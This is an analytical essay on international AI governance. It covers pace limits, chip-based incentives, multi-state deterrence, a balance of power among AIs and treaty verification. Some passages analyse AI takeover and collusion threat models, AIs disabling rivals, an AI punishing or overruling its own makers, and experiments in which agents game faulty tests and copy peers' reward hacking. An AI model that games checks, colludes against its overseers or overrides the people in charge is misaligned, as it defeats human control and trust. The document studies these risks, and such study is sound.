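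An auditor could check a company's compliance without taking away its weights or training methods. The auditor could examine the records on the company's premises and tell competitors only whether the company had kept within the limit. Competitors would then learn of any cheating but not who was ahead. The White House accord of September already commits the companies to having an outside auditor, who could take on this job, but it doesn't set a limit on pace for the auditor to check.

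The usual objection to slowing down is that rivals who do not will gain ground. Amodei raised it himself, warning that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a serious national security risk. How soon they would do so depends on how much the leaders slow down. Suppose Chinese laboratories are six months behind and keep up their present pace. If American laboratories drop to 80 percent of normal speed, their lead lasts 30 months. At half speed it lasts 12 months, and if they stop completely it lasts 6. The lead would last longer if Chinese laboratories depend on copying American advances, because there would be fewer to copy.

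So the objection is weak against a mild slowdown of a year or so and strong against an open-ended one that China has not joined. A slowdown that included China would need a common limit, which might restrict how fast training runs grow rather than how large they can get. For example, both countries could agree to let their largest training runs double each year instead of quadrupling. If one of them cheated and continued to quadruple, its largest run would be twice the permitted size after one year and eight times after three. Annual inspections would catch the cheating while the lead was still about six months of growth at the faster rate. The honest country could then return to quadrupling without being hopelessly behind.

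Errors do less harm under this sort of limit than under a ban, because a breach starts small. The limit would work much less well once most progress came from better algorithms instead of bigger training runs. Sarah Kreps doubts that the two governments will take aggressive action together. She told ABC News that both want to avoid a catastrophe but have also declared AI valuable for global competition.

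### When to use the brakes

Christiano thinks waiting would be a mistake. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can, and he sees a high risk of one within three years. He also expects progress to speed up within the next year or two as AI automates AI research. In his third lecture, he calls for immediate action, including transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination. He thinks the world should probably slow down now, until it has the security, governance and risk management to stop later, when stopping matters most.

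This differs from the advice to build up a lead and use it at the most dangerous moment, as Aschenbrenner and MacAskill propose in their different ways. A month of delay is probably more useful at that moment than today, since researchers can study the dangerous systems directly, but it is useless if nobody can stop. Suppose a country can delay for six months in total and has a 30 percent chance of being able to stop at the critical time. If it saves all six months, it can expect to use 1.8 of them. If it uses three months now on preparations that raise the chance to 70 percent, it can expect to use 2.1 of the remaining three, on top of whatever safety work it did in the meantime.

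The result would be different if preparations raised the chance only to 50 percent. The value of a slowdown therefore depends largely on whether governments use it to set up reporting rules, train inspectors and agree on tests, which would make a later stop easier. If everyone just waited, the pause would use up the lead with little benefit.

His timetable also leaves little time for diplomacy. Washington and Beijing went from a first dialogue in September to a promise of unspecified guardrails in November, which is quick for arms control. But if automated research speeds up in 2027, limits that take five years to negotiate will come too late. That favours simple limits on things both governments can already count.

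### Paying for restraint with chips

Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) adds a material reward for restraint, which so far has been rewarded only with restraint by others. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, the programme President Eisenhower announced in 1953, under which the United States offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. O'Keefe proposes that the United States and its allies make three commitments about frontier AI. They would regulate its development and use at home to protect public safety and global security. They would share the benefits of safe systems widely, especially with states that would otherwise miss out. They would also coordinate to prevent non-members from undermining the first two commitments.

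The third commitment depends on control of the chip supply, which runs largely through American allies and Taiwan. A state that keeps the rules could get chips, computing time or the use of finished models, and could lose all three if it broke the rules. Member states would keep their separate projects, so they would not need to agree on who governs a joint one.

Atoms for Peace is an encouraging precedent because many countries accepted inspections in return for help with civilian nuclear technology. But India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor supplied by Canada that used American heavy water. Chips are just as easy to misuse after delivery, so a coalition could reduce the risk by offering computing time through the cloud, which it can withdraw, instead of shipping the hardware.

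Cutting off an offender's chip supply works slowly because the offender keeps the chips it already has. If everyone else doubles their stock each year, the offender's stock relative to theirs falls to half its starting level after one year and a quarter after two. That would be a heavy penalty for a country that expected to compete for a decade, but it would hardly matter to one that expected an intelligence recursion to succeed in six months. The coalition would therefore have to limit in advance how many chips any one project could gather.

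Current American policy uses the same leverage but offers little in return for good behaviour. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Trump then said he wanted to sell China only older chips and could accept selling it none, according to KJZZ. He also suggested to Fox News that China might buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. On these terms, China's access depends on the age of the chips, so adopting stricter AI safety rules would not gain Beijing more access.

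US leverage from chips may not last. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the H200 chips it was allowed to buy because it was trying to develop its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind. If he is right on both points, an offer of chips in exchange for restraint is worth more to China now than it will be later. But a US president would find it hard to justify to Congress supplying a rival's AI industry, and China would have to accept that the United States could cut off the chips again.

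### Letting every member intervene

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy (MSADS) is more demanding than any of these. It assumes that limits on separate projects will be evaded. While party to the treaty banning biological weapons, the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme of about 40,000 people, which Western intelligence underestimated by a factor of ten until defectors described it. AI could be easier to hide. Developers can spread training across many sites, and more efficient training and better post-training techniques may together increase what a fixed set of chips can do roughly tenfold each year.

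MSADS would create an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources to concentrate most frontier compute in a few secure facilities and coordinate AI development there. Nobody could build or run AI above an agreed threshold outside these facilities. The organisation's decision-making would at first follow the model of the European Coal and Steel Community, which placed the coal and steel industries of six countries under a common authority after the Second World War.

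The organisation and its member states would both enforce the limits. The organisation would control compute and models, and could cut off a project's access to them. Member states would do their own monitoring and could intervene with measures ranging from collective off-switches to, in an extreme case, action by a single state. This extends MAIM to many states and to the organisation itself, which its members could stop if it tried to use its compute to dominate them.

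If the organisation held most but not all frontier compute, the rest could still become more effective. For example, if it held 90 percent and the remaining 10 percent became ten times more effective in a year, that remainder could then do what all of the world's frontier compute can do today. At that rate, the threshold for outside work would have to fall by a factor of ten each year to keep outside capabilities constant. MSADS allows for adjustable thresholds, but each reduction would forbid work that somebody was already doing lawfully.

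When more members can enforce an agreement, it is more likely that at least one will act on a real violation, but also that one will act on a false alarm. Suppose each of ten members independently has a 20 percent chance of detecting and stopping a given violation, and a 2 percent chance each year of intervening by mistake. The group would then have about an 89 percent chance of stopping the violation, and about an 18 percent chance each year of at least one mistaken intervention.

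| Rule | Chance of stopping a violation | Chance of a mistaken intervention in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Any one member may act | 89% | 18% |
| Two members must act together | 62% | 1.6% |

Requiring two members to agree removes nearly all mistakes but lets many more violations through. A sensible design might let any one member pause a project for a few days but require several to agree before disabling it for longer. However, a state allowed to act alone in extreme cases would decide for itself which cases were extreme.

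MSADS calls for this much because states with equally capable AI models could still become unequal. A state that let AI run its factories more aggressively than others did could pull ahead and quickly turn its robots and factories to military purposes. The members would therefore have to supervise what people use AI for as well as how capable it is. The arrangement would then reach far into each country's economy, and it would be hard to say how separate the projects still were.

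The United States would have to give up the most, since it has by far the most compute. MSADS relies on France, Britain, the European Union and other willing states to change the US government's mind. They would form an open coalition and announce in advance, in deliberately ambiguous terms, what kind of project might lead them to intervene. It is hard to imagine a French president ordering an attack on an American data centre while France depends on the United States as an ally. The announcements might still persuade people in Washington that a race would be dangerous, and European governments could more believably threaten to restrict the supply of chipmaking equipment. But the more countries claim a right to intervene, the greater the risk that one of them will misread what it sees.

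### Punishing a winner who cheated

Under all of these arrangements, there may be nobody able to punish a party that cheats and wins. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes that the superintelligence itself punish such a party.

He wants a broad public agreement that anyone who gains an advantage by breaking a rule on AI development should lose more than they gained. Companies and governments would still have to negotiate the rules themselves. If the agreement were widely known, a future AI would almost certainly learn of it in training. An AI that shared ordinary human values would understand treachery and might withhold rewards from the people who had cheated to build it, or punish them. Anyone tempted to cheat would have to consider this beforehand.

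In the earlier worked example, punishment would not have to be certain to deter a cheat, but it would have to be more than a remote possibility. Racing alone in that prisoner's dilemma, with a 5 percent risk of losing control, has an expected payoff of 50. If the AI might take away the prize, racing alone stops being worthwhile once the chance of that exceeds about 53 percent. If the AI would also impose a loss of 100, the threshold falls to about 26 percent.

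Even a 26 percent chance may be too high, because a party that cheats also trains the AI and can train it to obey its operators whatever they have done. Manheim answers that an AI indifferent to earlier commitments would be untrustworthy and therefore a disaster for its own creators, but that doesn't follow for every kind of AI. A system might be indifferent to treaties and still reliably do what its operators ask, which many governments would consider a success. An AI could also learn about an agreement from its training data without caring about it.

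The AI might choose not to punish a breach. By the time it exists, the threat has already failed to prevent the breach, and punishment would not undo it. A benevolent AI might decide that punishing a government would mostly hurt citizens who had no part in the decision. It would also have to judge excuses, since a state that broke the agreement would probably claim that its rival broke it first. The AI could instead take away the winners' advantage and share the benefits with everyone, which would do less harm than revenge. In the worked example, though, this milder response would deter a state only if it were more likely than not.

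The agreement also conflicts with safety. An AI that confiscates its makers' winnings overrules the people in charge of it, so developers who want to keep control of their systems would try to train that tendency out. Xi's demand that AI always remain under human control would rule it out too. The agreement would work only if developers let the AI judge them or could not stop it, and the second possibility is close to the loss of control that the rules are meant to prevent.

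Manheim claims only that the agreement would shift incentives at least marginally, and it would take very little effort to make. It would probably most affect people who already intend to give their AI broad human values, since they have the most reason to expect the AI's disapproval. Someone who wants a perfectly obedient system has less to fear, and the agreement may even give them a reason to make the AI more obedient.

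## Keeping a balance of power among AI systems

Under Manheim's proposal, a single superintelligence would judge the people who built it. Many writers would rather not trust any one AI that much, and hope instead that many powerful systems, built by different developers and serving different people, would keep one another in check.

This hope is justified only if many AI systems of similar power will exist and their rivalry would protect people. The first condition could hold without the second, though they are easy to confuse because a close race between developers seems to support both. AI systems could balance one another perfectly and still leave people with nothing. Similarly, Russia, Prussia and Austria kept the balance among themselves partly by dividing up Poland between 1772 and 1795.

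### One AI or many

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) uses "singleton" to mean a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its territory, such as taxation. It could be a superintelligent machine, a dictatorship or a democratic world republic. In a multipolar scenario, no single agent takes over the world.

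Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form. His reasons were that human societies have grown from bands into states and international organisations, that a decisive lead in AI could let one agency stop others from catching up, and that better surveillance might then make its rule permanent. He thought a singleton could end arms races and other contests that nobody can stop alone. But if it went bad, the whole civilisation would go bad with it, because it would not face the pressure that badly run states face today, when they lose people to emigration and fall behind their neighbours. His forecast is about the long run, so it is compatible with a multipolar period that lasts long enough to matter to everyone now alive.

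In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model how such a period might begin or fail to. They assume that the first AGI to become powerful will want to disable its potential rivals, and that a second one, arriving after some lag, will try to protect itself. The first ends up alone if

attack time < lag + defence time.

Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 3. If the second AGI lags the first by 15 days, its defence is ready on day 18, before the first can attack, and both survive. If it lags by 60 days, it loses. When Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein let the attack time, defence time and lag vary randomly around the values in the 15-day case, the chance of a single winner is about 0.3 percent.

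The time an AGI takes to become powerful drops out of this formula if it is the same for both. It seems doubtful that this time is irrelevant if progress accelerates. In Bostrom's example, two projects each need nine months to reach the point where an AI drives most of its own improvement, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would then finish three months before its rival reached the nine-month point. The formula leaves out this gap in capability because it makes an attack depend only on timing, however unequal the two sides are.

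Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively argue that attacks will be quicker than defences, which would favour a single winner. Their main evidence is cybersecurity, where an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. If a program has 100 flaws and each side finds one at random, there is only a 1% chance that the defender has fixed the flaw the attacker found. Heavy investment shifts the advantage toward the defender, who may eventually find nearly all the flaws.

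The odds also change if an AI can choose whether to attack. Suppose it values ruling alone at 100, living alongside its rivals at 60, and a failed attack at 40. It should attack if its chance of success is above one in three. If retaliation and lost trade lower the value of a failed attack to −60, it should attack only if its chance is above three in four. More rivals discourage an attack, because an AI that wants to rule alone has to beat them all. If it had a 90 percent chance of beating each of 12 rivals, and the outcomes were independent, its chance of beating all of them would be about 28 percent.

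Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore recommend making failed attacks harmful to the attacker, giving defenders a head start, and keeping each AI unsure of whether it is ahead. They are less sure about encouraging more AGI projects, which would shorten the lag between projects but make it harder for humanity to decide not to build such systems at all.

Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, thinks we are more likely to end up with many AIs than one, mainly because a lead matters little unless capabilities double several times before rivals catch up. A three-month lead makes an AI twice as capable as its rival if capabilities double every three months, but about 8,000 times as capable if they double every week. Millidge expects the slower pace because training a successor takes three to six months, chips and power stations take longer to build, and each further step of improvement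 seems to need about twice the resources of the last. These diminishing returns would let followers gradually close the gap. He holds this view only weakly, because an AI might learn to improve itself without training a successor from scratch.

A leader could also pull ahead slowly if its size helped it grow faster. Large human organisations eventually suffer from poor communication and selfish officials, but these problems might affect AIs much less. Millidge argues that the others would unite against the leader, as players do in multiplayer strategy games such as *Civilization*. If the leader has 30 percent of all resources and four rivals have 17.5 percent each, it is stronger than any one of them but weaker than any two combined. He expects a fairly stable oligopoly to result.

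Games are weak evidence for this because their players can talk instantly and mostly care about winning. A real leader might hide its strength, or win over one member of the coalition by offering it a share of the gains. Still, Millidge reasonably explains how several AIs could coexist for some time, so it matters how much they would protect people.

### How many friendly AIs are enough

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think a world with many AIs is safer than one dominated by a single AI. They offer a thought experiment in which each new AI has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values. If one AI wins, there is a 10 percent chance that it shares those values, but if a large number survive, about a tenth of them will.

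Whether that is better depends on how many friendly AIs people need. The table shows the chances with ten equally powerful AIs, assuming each turns out friendly or not independently of the others.

| What humanity needs | If each AI has a 10% chance of being friendly | If each has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| The only AI to be friendly | 10% | 50% |
| At least one of ten | 65% | 99.9% |
| At least three of ten | 7% | 95% |
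| At least six of ten | 0.01% | 38% |

Numbers help a great deal if one friendly AI can protect everyone, and do harm if people need a majority.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think a minority share of power might be enough for people, because small states often gain influence by joining coalitions. If two rival AIs each had 45 percent of the world's power and people had 10 percent, any two of the three could outweigh the third, so both AIs would have a reason to seek human support. But people would lose this influence if one AI reached 51 percent or if the two AIs sided with each other.

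People would also need to keep that 10 percent. According to *Superintelligence 17*, a reading guide to part of Bostrom's 2014 book, he expects that cheap machine substitutes would push wages down to about what the machines cost, perhaps too little to live on. Owners of capital would receive all the income. If he is right, human influence would depend on ownership and law, because human labour would no longer be worth bargaining for.

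With many AIs, people would also have more than one chance to get things right. The builders of a singleton must succeed the first time, but a flawed AI among many would soon be followed by better ones. Millidge points out that researchers in 2015 could not have designed a way to make GPT-4 behave, because they did not foresee systems like it. They later worked out reasonably good methods by trial and error on the models that came before it. Trial and error works only if people survive the errors, which depends on whether other systems can contain a bad one.

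### Systems that expose one another

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks people could use superintelligent systems safely without trusting any of them. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed replacing the single all-purpose agent with many separate services. His later essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* describes how these services might run a large project. Some systems would compete to propose plans, and others would compete to criticise them. People would choose a plan, specialised systems would carry out its parts, and other systems would monitor the work and report back.

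The obvious danger is that the systems would secretly work together. Drexler lists conditions that make this easier or harder:

| Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|
| There are few systems | There are many |
| A plot can succeed although some refuse to join | One refusal ruins it |
| The systems have similar histories and goals | Their histories differ and their goals conflict |
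| They can communicate freely | Information flows through a few limited channels |
| They make repeated decisions that others can observe | Each decision stands alone and is hard to observe |
| They all know these facts about their situation | They know little about it |

Having more AIs can make a plot less attractive to each of them. Suppose several AIs could seize a prize worth 100 and split it equally, but only if none of them exposes the plot. Each AI is 95 percent sure that any given one of the others will stay silent. With two AIs, joining the plot has an expected value of 47.5 for each. With twenty, the expected value is only 1.9, because each AI's share is smaller and 19 others must all stay silent. People could therefore get an honest report from one of twenty AIs with a much smaller reward than they would need to offer one of two.

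Critics reply that entities much cleverer than people would see that cooperating benefits them all, and would predict one another well enough to do it. If each AI were 99.9 percent sure of each of the others, joining the twenty-member plot would be worth 4.9 percent of the prize. A 5 percent reward for exposing the plot would still be worth more, but if the prize is the world, the AI would have to believe that people would hand over 5 percent of it. People would also have to recognise a true accusation. Drexler's conditions seem most useful for systems that are not yet much more capable than the people who set them up.

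His plan allows all the systems to have the same owner. A government with sole control of advanced AI could run a hundred systems that checked one another, which might catch dangerous mistakes, but it could also retrain or switch off any that objected to its orders. The systems could limit the government as well only if some of them were outside its control.

### Bargains that leave people out

AI systems with different owners could make deals instead of colluding in secret. Two AIs with very different goals might both prefer to remove human control and toss a coin for the result, if each would otherwise get almost nothing it wanted. Millidge suggests that rival AIs could escape an endless standoff by sharing resources in proportion to their power. Under such a deal, people would have no claim to resources unless they held some power, and with 10 percent of the power they might get 10 percent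 of the resources.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that AIs would fight instead of bargaining. They rely on Fearon's work on why states go to war even when a deal would leave both sides better off: each side may bluff about its strength, and neither can be sure that the other will keep its word. An AI that gives something up may later face a stronger rival. But a failure to bargain would not necessarily help people, who could die as bystanders in a long war between AIs. People would be safest if AIs could keep agreements and people had enough power to be a party to them.

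The assumption also affects Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's advice to keep AIs unsure of who is ahead. Uncertainty makes an attack less attractive to an AI that cannot bargain. But if AIs can bargain, uncertainty about relative strength is one cause of war, so openness might be safer.

### Losing control through competition

People might also lose out without any AI deciding to harm them. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes*, tells several versions of a story he calls the Production Web. In one, companies adopt software that can do most of a manager's job. Companies that hold back lose business, so nearly all of them automate. The automated companies trade mostly with one another because human partners are too slow. Within a few years they have replaced almost all their workers, who receive generous pensions.

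Goods become very cheap, so nobody can show in court that consumers have suffered. Regulators can't follow the transactions, and directors can't tell whether their companies serve people or merely keep them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies' well-defended factories. These factories gradually use up or ruin resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

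Critch then changes the details, but the ending is the same whether engineers lose their jobs before managers do or banks automate and keep up with the companies. Countries with strict rules relax them because countries with loose rules are booming. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. Likewise, persuading or shutting down one company would change little while the pressure to produce continued.

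In a faster version of this scenario, three automated organisations cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. One grows a little faster than the others, but they avoid a war through a truce that divides the planet and the space above it into three sectors. Humans still die out, even though the balance of power among the organisations holds.

The weak point of Critch's story is that competition alone does not explain why the companies stop serving their owners. The story also depends on unreliable AI, because the companies pursue opaque goals that resulted from training for good business practice. A company whose AI did what its shareholders wanted could automate just as fully and trade just as quickly, then spend its profits on farmland and clean air.

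Competition could still reduce the influence of AIs that behave well. Suppose two AI-run companies start out equal. One reinvests everything and grows by 20 percent a year, while the other spends a tenth of its surplus on what people want and grows by 18 percent. After 50 years the second holds about 30 percent of their combined wealth, and after 200 years about 3 percent. But after just 50 years, the second company is nearly 4,000 times richer than when it started, so the people it serves could live very well. Their safety would depend on whether the larger company kept respecting their property.

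Besides the goals of individual systems, Critch wants researchers to work on reducing competitive pressure and making interactions more cooperative. Both would be hard in a world where nobody is in charge. Bostrom thinks the ability to solve this sort of problem is the one thing all singletons have in common. A balance of power avoids a singleton's dangers, but people would need some other way to enforce rules on every competitor, such as negotiated limits between states.

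### Attack, defence and the number of attackers

If attack is easier than defence, each additional AI adds danger. Suppose each of 100 systems independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. Over ten years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63 percent. A single AI with the same failure rate would pose a risk of about 1 percent. If defences stopped 99 of every 100 attempts, the 100 systems would be about as safe as the single AI without defences.

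Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, has argued since 2023 for speeding up technologies that protect people more easily than they harm them. He calls this "d/acc", for defensive or decentralised acceleration. Examples include vaccines, cleaner indoor air and software that is much harder to break into. Widely available protection would let people resist an attacker without relying on a central authority, and much of it would be useful even if AI never attacked anyone. Drexler similarly wants to use AI to build strong defences before anyone can launch the attacks those defences are meant to stop.

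Millidge compares badly behaved AIs to criminals, who do not take over society because most people cooperate and the police can usually deal with the rest. The comparison works if attack and defence are about equally easy, but not if attack remains easier, as Barnett and Scher expect, and one criminal can release a pandemic. Much also depends on how quickly defences can be put in place. A company can patch software within days, but refitting the ventilation of a country's buildings would take years.

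Millidge notes that defences that prevent a hostile AI from disabling its rivals also prevent a friendly AI from disabling hostile ones. Defensive technology therefore makes a multipolar world more likely as well as more bearable, which might be a drawback for someone who thinks a trustworthy singleton is achievable.

### Failures that coincide

The figures so far are based on the assumption that AI systems fail independently. Suppose three AI checkers examine a project and each misses 10 percent of dangerous faults. All three will miss the same fault 0.1 percent of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 10 percent of the time if they have the same blind spots.

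| Share of each checker's misses that all three have in common | Faults that get past all three |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| One tenth | 1.1% |
| Half | 5.0% |
| All | 10% |

Even a small overlap in what the checkers miss removes most of the benefit of using several. Adding more checkers does not help much. If each one misses 10 percent of faults, and half of those misses come from a shared blind spot, a thousand checkers would still let 5 percent of faults through.

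AI systems can fail together because developers train them on much of the same text, copy one another's methods and run them on similar chips and software. Shared flaws also weaken the argument that having many rivals discourages an attack. In the earlier example with 12 rivals, the attacker's chance of beating them all would rise from 28 percent to as much as 90 percent if one flaw exposed them all.

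AI systems that start out independent can also become less independent by working together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. They were told not to work around the tests. An agent could submit correct code and fail, stop and report the problem, or cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer needed to pass.

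When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, each agent could read a file of its teammates' earlier submissions, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat there, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Three independent agents would all cheat about once in 3,000 trials if each had a 7 percent chance of cheating, but in 83 percent of trials if each had a 94 percent chance.

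Catching the cheats did not fully stop cheating from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats. The reviewer and the workers were copies of the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so a system can be good at judging copies of itself if it has a different job. But the workers could still read the rejected code, and 34 percent of them cheated after seeing it. Vaid suggests testing whether removing such code from the shared file would stop the spread.

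Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, and no work was marked as accepted. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. The overall cheating rate rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds, but reached only 12 percent when honest agents posted warnings. Warnings worked much less well when the record showed a cheat as accepted. In a separate experiment with small teams, 82 percent of agents cheated after a warning in that case, compared with 20 percent otherwise.

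These agents copied what seemed to work and to be allowed. They were not colluding, since they did not bargain or plan anything against people. The results still weaken the case for a balance of power that relies on many copies of one model with a common workspace, an arrangement that has several of the features on the left side of Drexler's table. They also give some support to his advice to limit communication, since agents cheated much less often when they had no accepted cheat to look at. But cutting off communication would not have stopped all the cheating. In one experiment, 33 percent of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the shared file was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

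The results are weaker evidence about systems from different companies. About 80 percent of the agents were copies of Luna, every task was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Every other OpenAI model in the study also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, as did two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it could see an accepted cheat. That is encouraging for using diverse systems to check one another, but Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the choice of company alone does not guarantee a reliable checker.

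Similar behaviour has occurred outside Vaid's experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how misconduct apparently spread among a swarm of OpenAI agents through a message board, with no evidence that any of them tried to report or stop it. The agents that found the board may already have been looking for ways to cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, quotes an agent from the Hugging Face break-in that recognised the attack as out of bounds but continued, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it". Redwood suspects that training agents to work in teams may teach them to copy their peers even when those peers misbehave.

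Some agents do object when others cheat. In Google DeepMind's *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026), a group of agents had to prove mathematical statements. After 37 honest solutions, one agent found a way to fool the automatic grader, and the group used it to clear the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. tbreak, a technology site, reports that about 24 percent of the agents acted as whistleblowers. They audited fake proofs, warned others, filed complaints and refused to take part, but they could not make anyone stop. AI systems that monitored one another outside the experiment would have the same problem unless they could cut off an offender's computing power or call on people who could.

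## Verifying that each arrangement is kept

People can cut off a project's computing power only if they know where its chips are, and they will want evidence of what the chips are doing before they try. Spies and satellites supply some of that evidence. If the parties consent, inspectors can also count chips, enter buildings, read records and question staff.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that declared work matches its owner's description and follows the rules, and that no undeclared work is taking place in known or hidden data centres. According to the paper, states could eventually do both for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, but many of the technologies do not exist yet or have never been tested against a determined cheat. Chinese and Western researchers jointly reached a similar view in *US-China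 Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published five days after the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. It describes methods of varying maturity that need more research and testing.

### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's technical governance team, is the most detailed plan. It sets out a full treaty, led by the United States and China, that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Looser limits between rivals would need many of the same checks. The treaty measures training in FLOP (arithmetic operations) and computing capacity in Nvidia H100 chips.

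- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or add more than 10²³ FLOP of training to a model that already exists.
- Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The inspectors see the code and data, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list.
- Smaller runs need no approval.
- Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared and monitored facility.

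These limits are low. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure to allow for better algorithms and unexpected abilities.

Under the treaty, each country would have 120 days to register its clusters, with serial numbers where available. It would then update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. An appendix sets a different timetable, covering clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, and those above 100 by day 100. The smallest would take two years. The appendix seems more realistic, but under it many small clusters would still be unregistered at the treaty's 120-day deadline.

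### How long a hidden cluster would need

An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in FP8, a low-precision number format. Scher and colleagues assume that it spends half its capacity on useful work, which leaves about 9.9 × 10¹⁴. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would therefore reach the 10²⁴ limit in

10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.01 million seconds, or 11.7 days.

This estimate also assumes fast connections between the chips. With a 16-bit format, which halves the speed, the run would take 23 days. The table applies the original assumptions to other clusters and to the 10²⁷ FLOP limit in MacAskill's plan for an Intelsat for AGI.

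| Cluster size in H100s | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP | Visible to satellites if nobody hides it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 117 days | Yes |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3.2 years | Mostly |
| 1,000 | 11.7 days | 32 years | Unreliably |
| 100 | 117 days | 320 years | No |
| 16 | 2 years | 2,000 years | No |

A low limit leaves a wide safety margin, but inspectors must find clusters that could fit in an ordinary office building. With a limit of 10²⁷, they could concentrate on very large sites, but developers could lawfully train models with a thousand times as much compute as under the low limit. Inspectors might also miss large sites. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that they could not rule out a deliberately concealed cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the upper end would be difficult to hide.

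### Counting chips

New chips are fairly easy to count because few companies are involved in making them. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing them, and three firms make the special memory they use. MIRI's draft would require each new AI chip to be tracked from the factory to a declared data centre, and would require production to halt wherever inspectors could not track the chips.

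Chips already in use are a bigger problem. *How to Catch a GPU* cites data linking 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. According to the paper, investigators could probably trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

Even an excellent inventory might not be enough to verify MIRI's limit. Suppose it missed 1 percent of the 20.2 million chips, each as fast as an H100, and one state had secretly put all the missing chips in one cluster. They would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than an hour and a half. If the inventory missed only 0.01 percent, they would need about six days. The missing chips would more likely be scattered among many owners, but a government worried about its main rival has to consider the worst case.

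Some of these checks are already in use for American export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) assesses ten methods that the United States could introduce within about a year. It rates checks of sales and shipping documents as relatively mature but not very effective, because smugglers can forge papers and hide behind shell companies. Cloud providers could report on large customers, much as banks do, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a company with its own chips doesn't go through a provider.

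A better test is for officials to choose serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or similar office. If an owner had diverted 5 percent of its chips, 60 requests would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one diverted chip. Rivals could use a jointly run depot instead of an embassy. The method is new, though, and works only for chips on a register. It reveals little except how many chips each owner has, but armies and intelligence agencies may not want even that known.

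### Satellites and electricity records

A treaty can make satellites more useful by forbidding countries to hide facilities from them. MIRI's draft treaty borrows this idea from the ABM Treaty. Under the draft, disguising a data centre to hide it from satellites would itself be a violation, whatever its chips were used for.

Satellites work well for detecting data centres down to about 10,000 H100s, which draw roughly 10 megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* explains that such a site needs cooling towers or large chillers that look odd on a small building. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. One image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but none of the four smaller ones.

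With a government's cooperation, inspectors could also search electricity records for large loads that hardly vary between day and night. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads, so inspectors would still have to visit the sites to tell them apart. The records would show a rival roughly how much capacity each company had.

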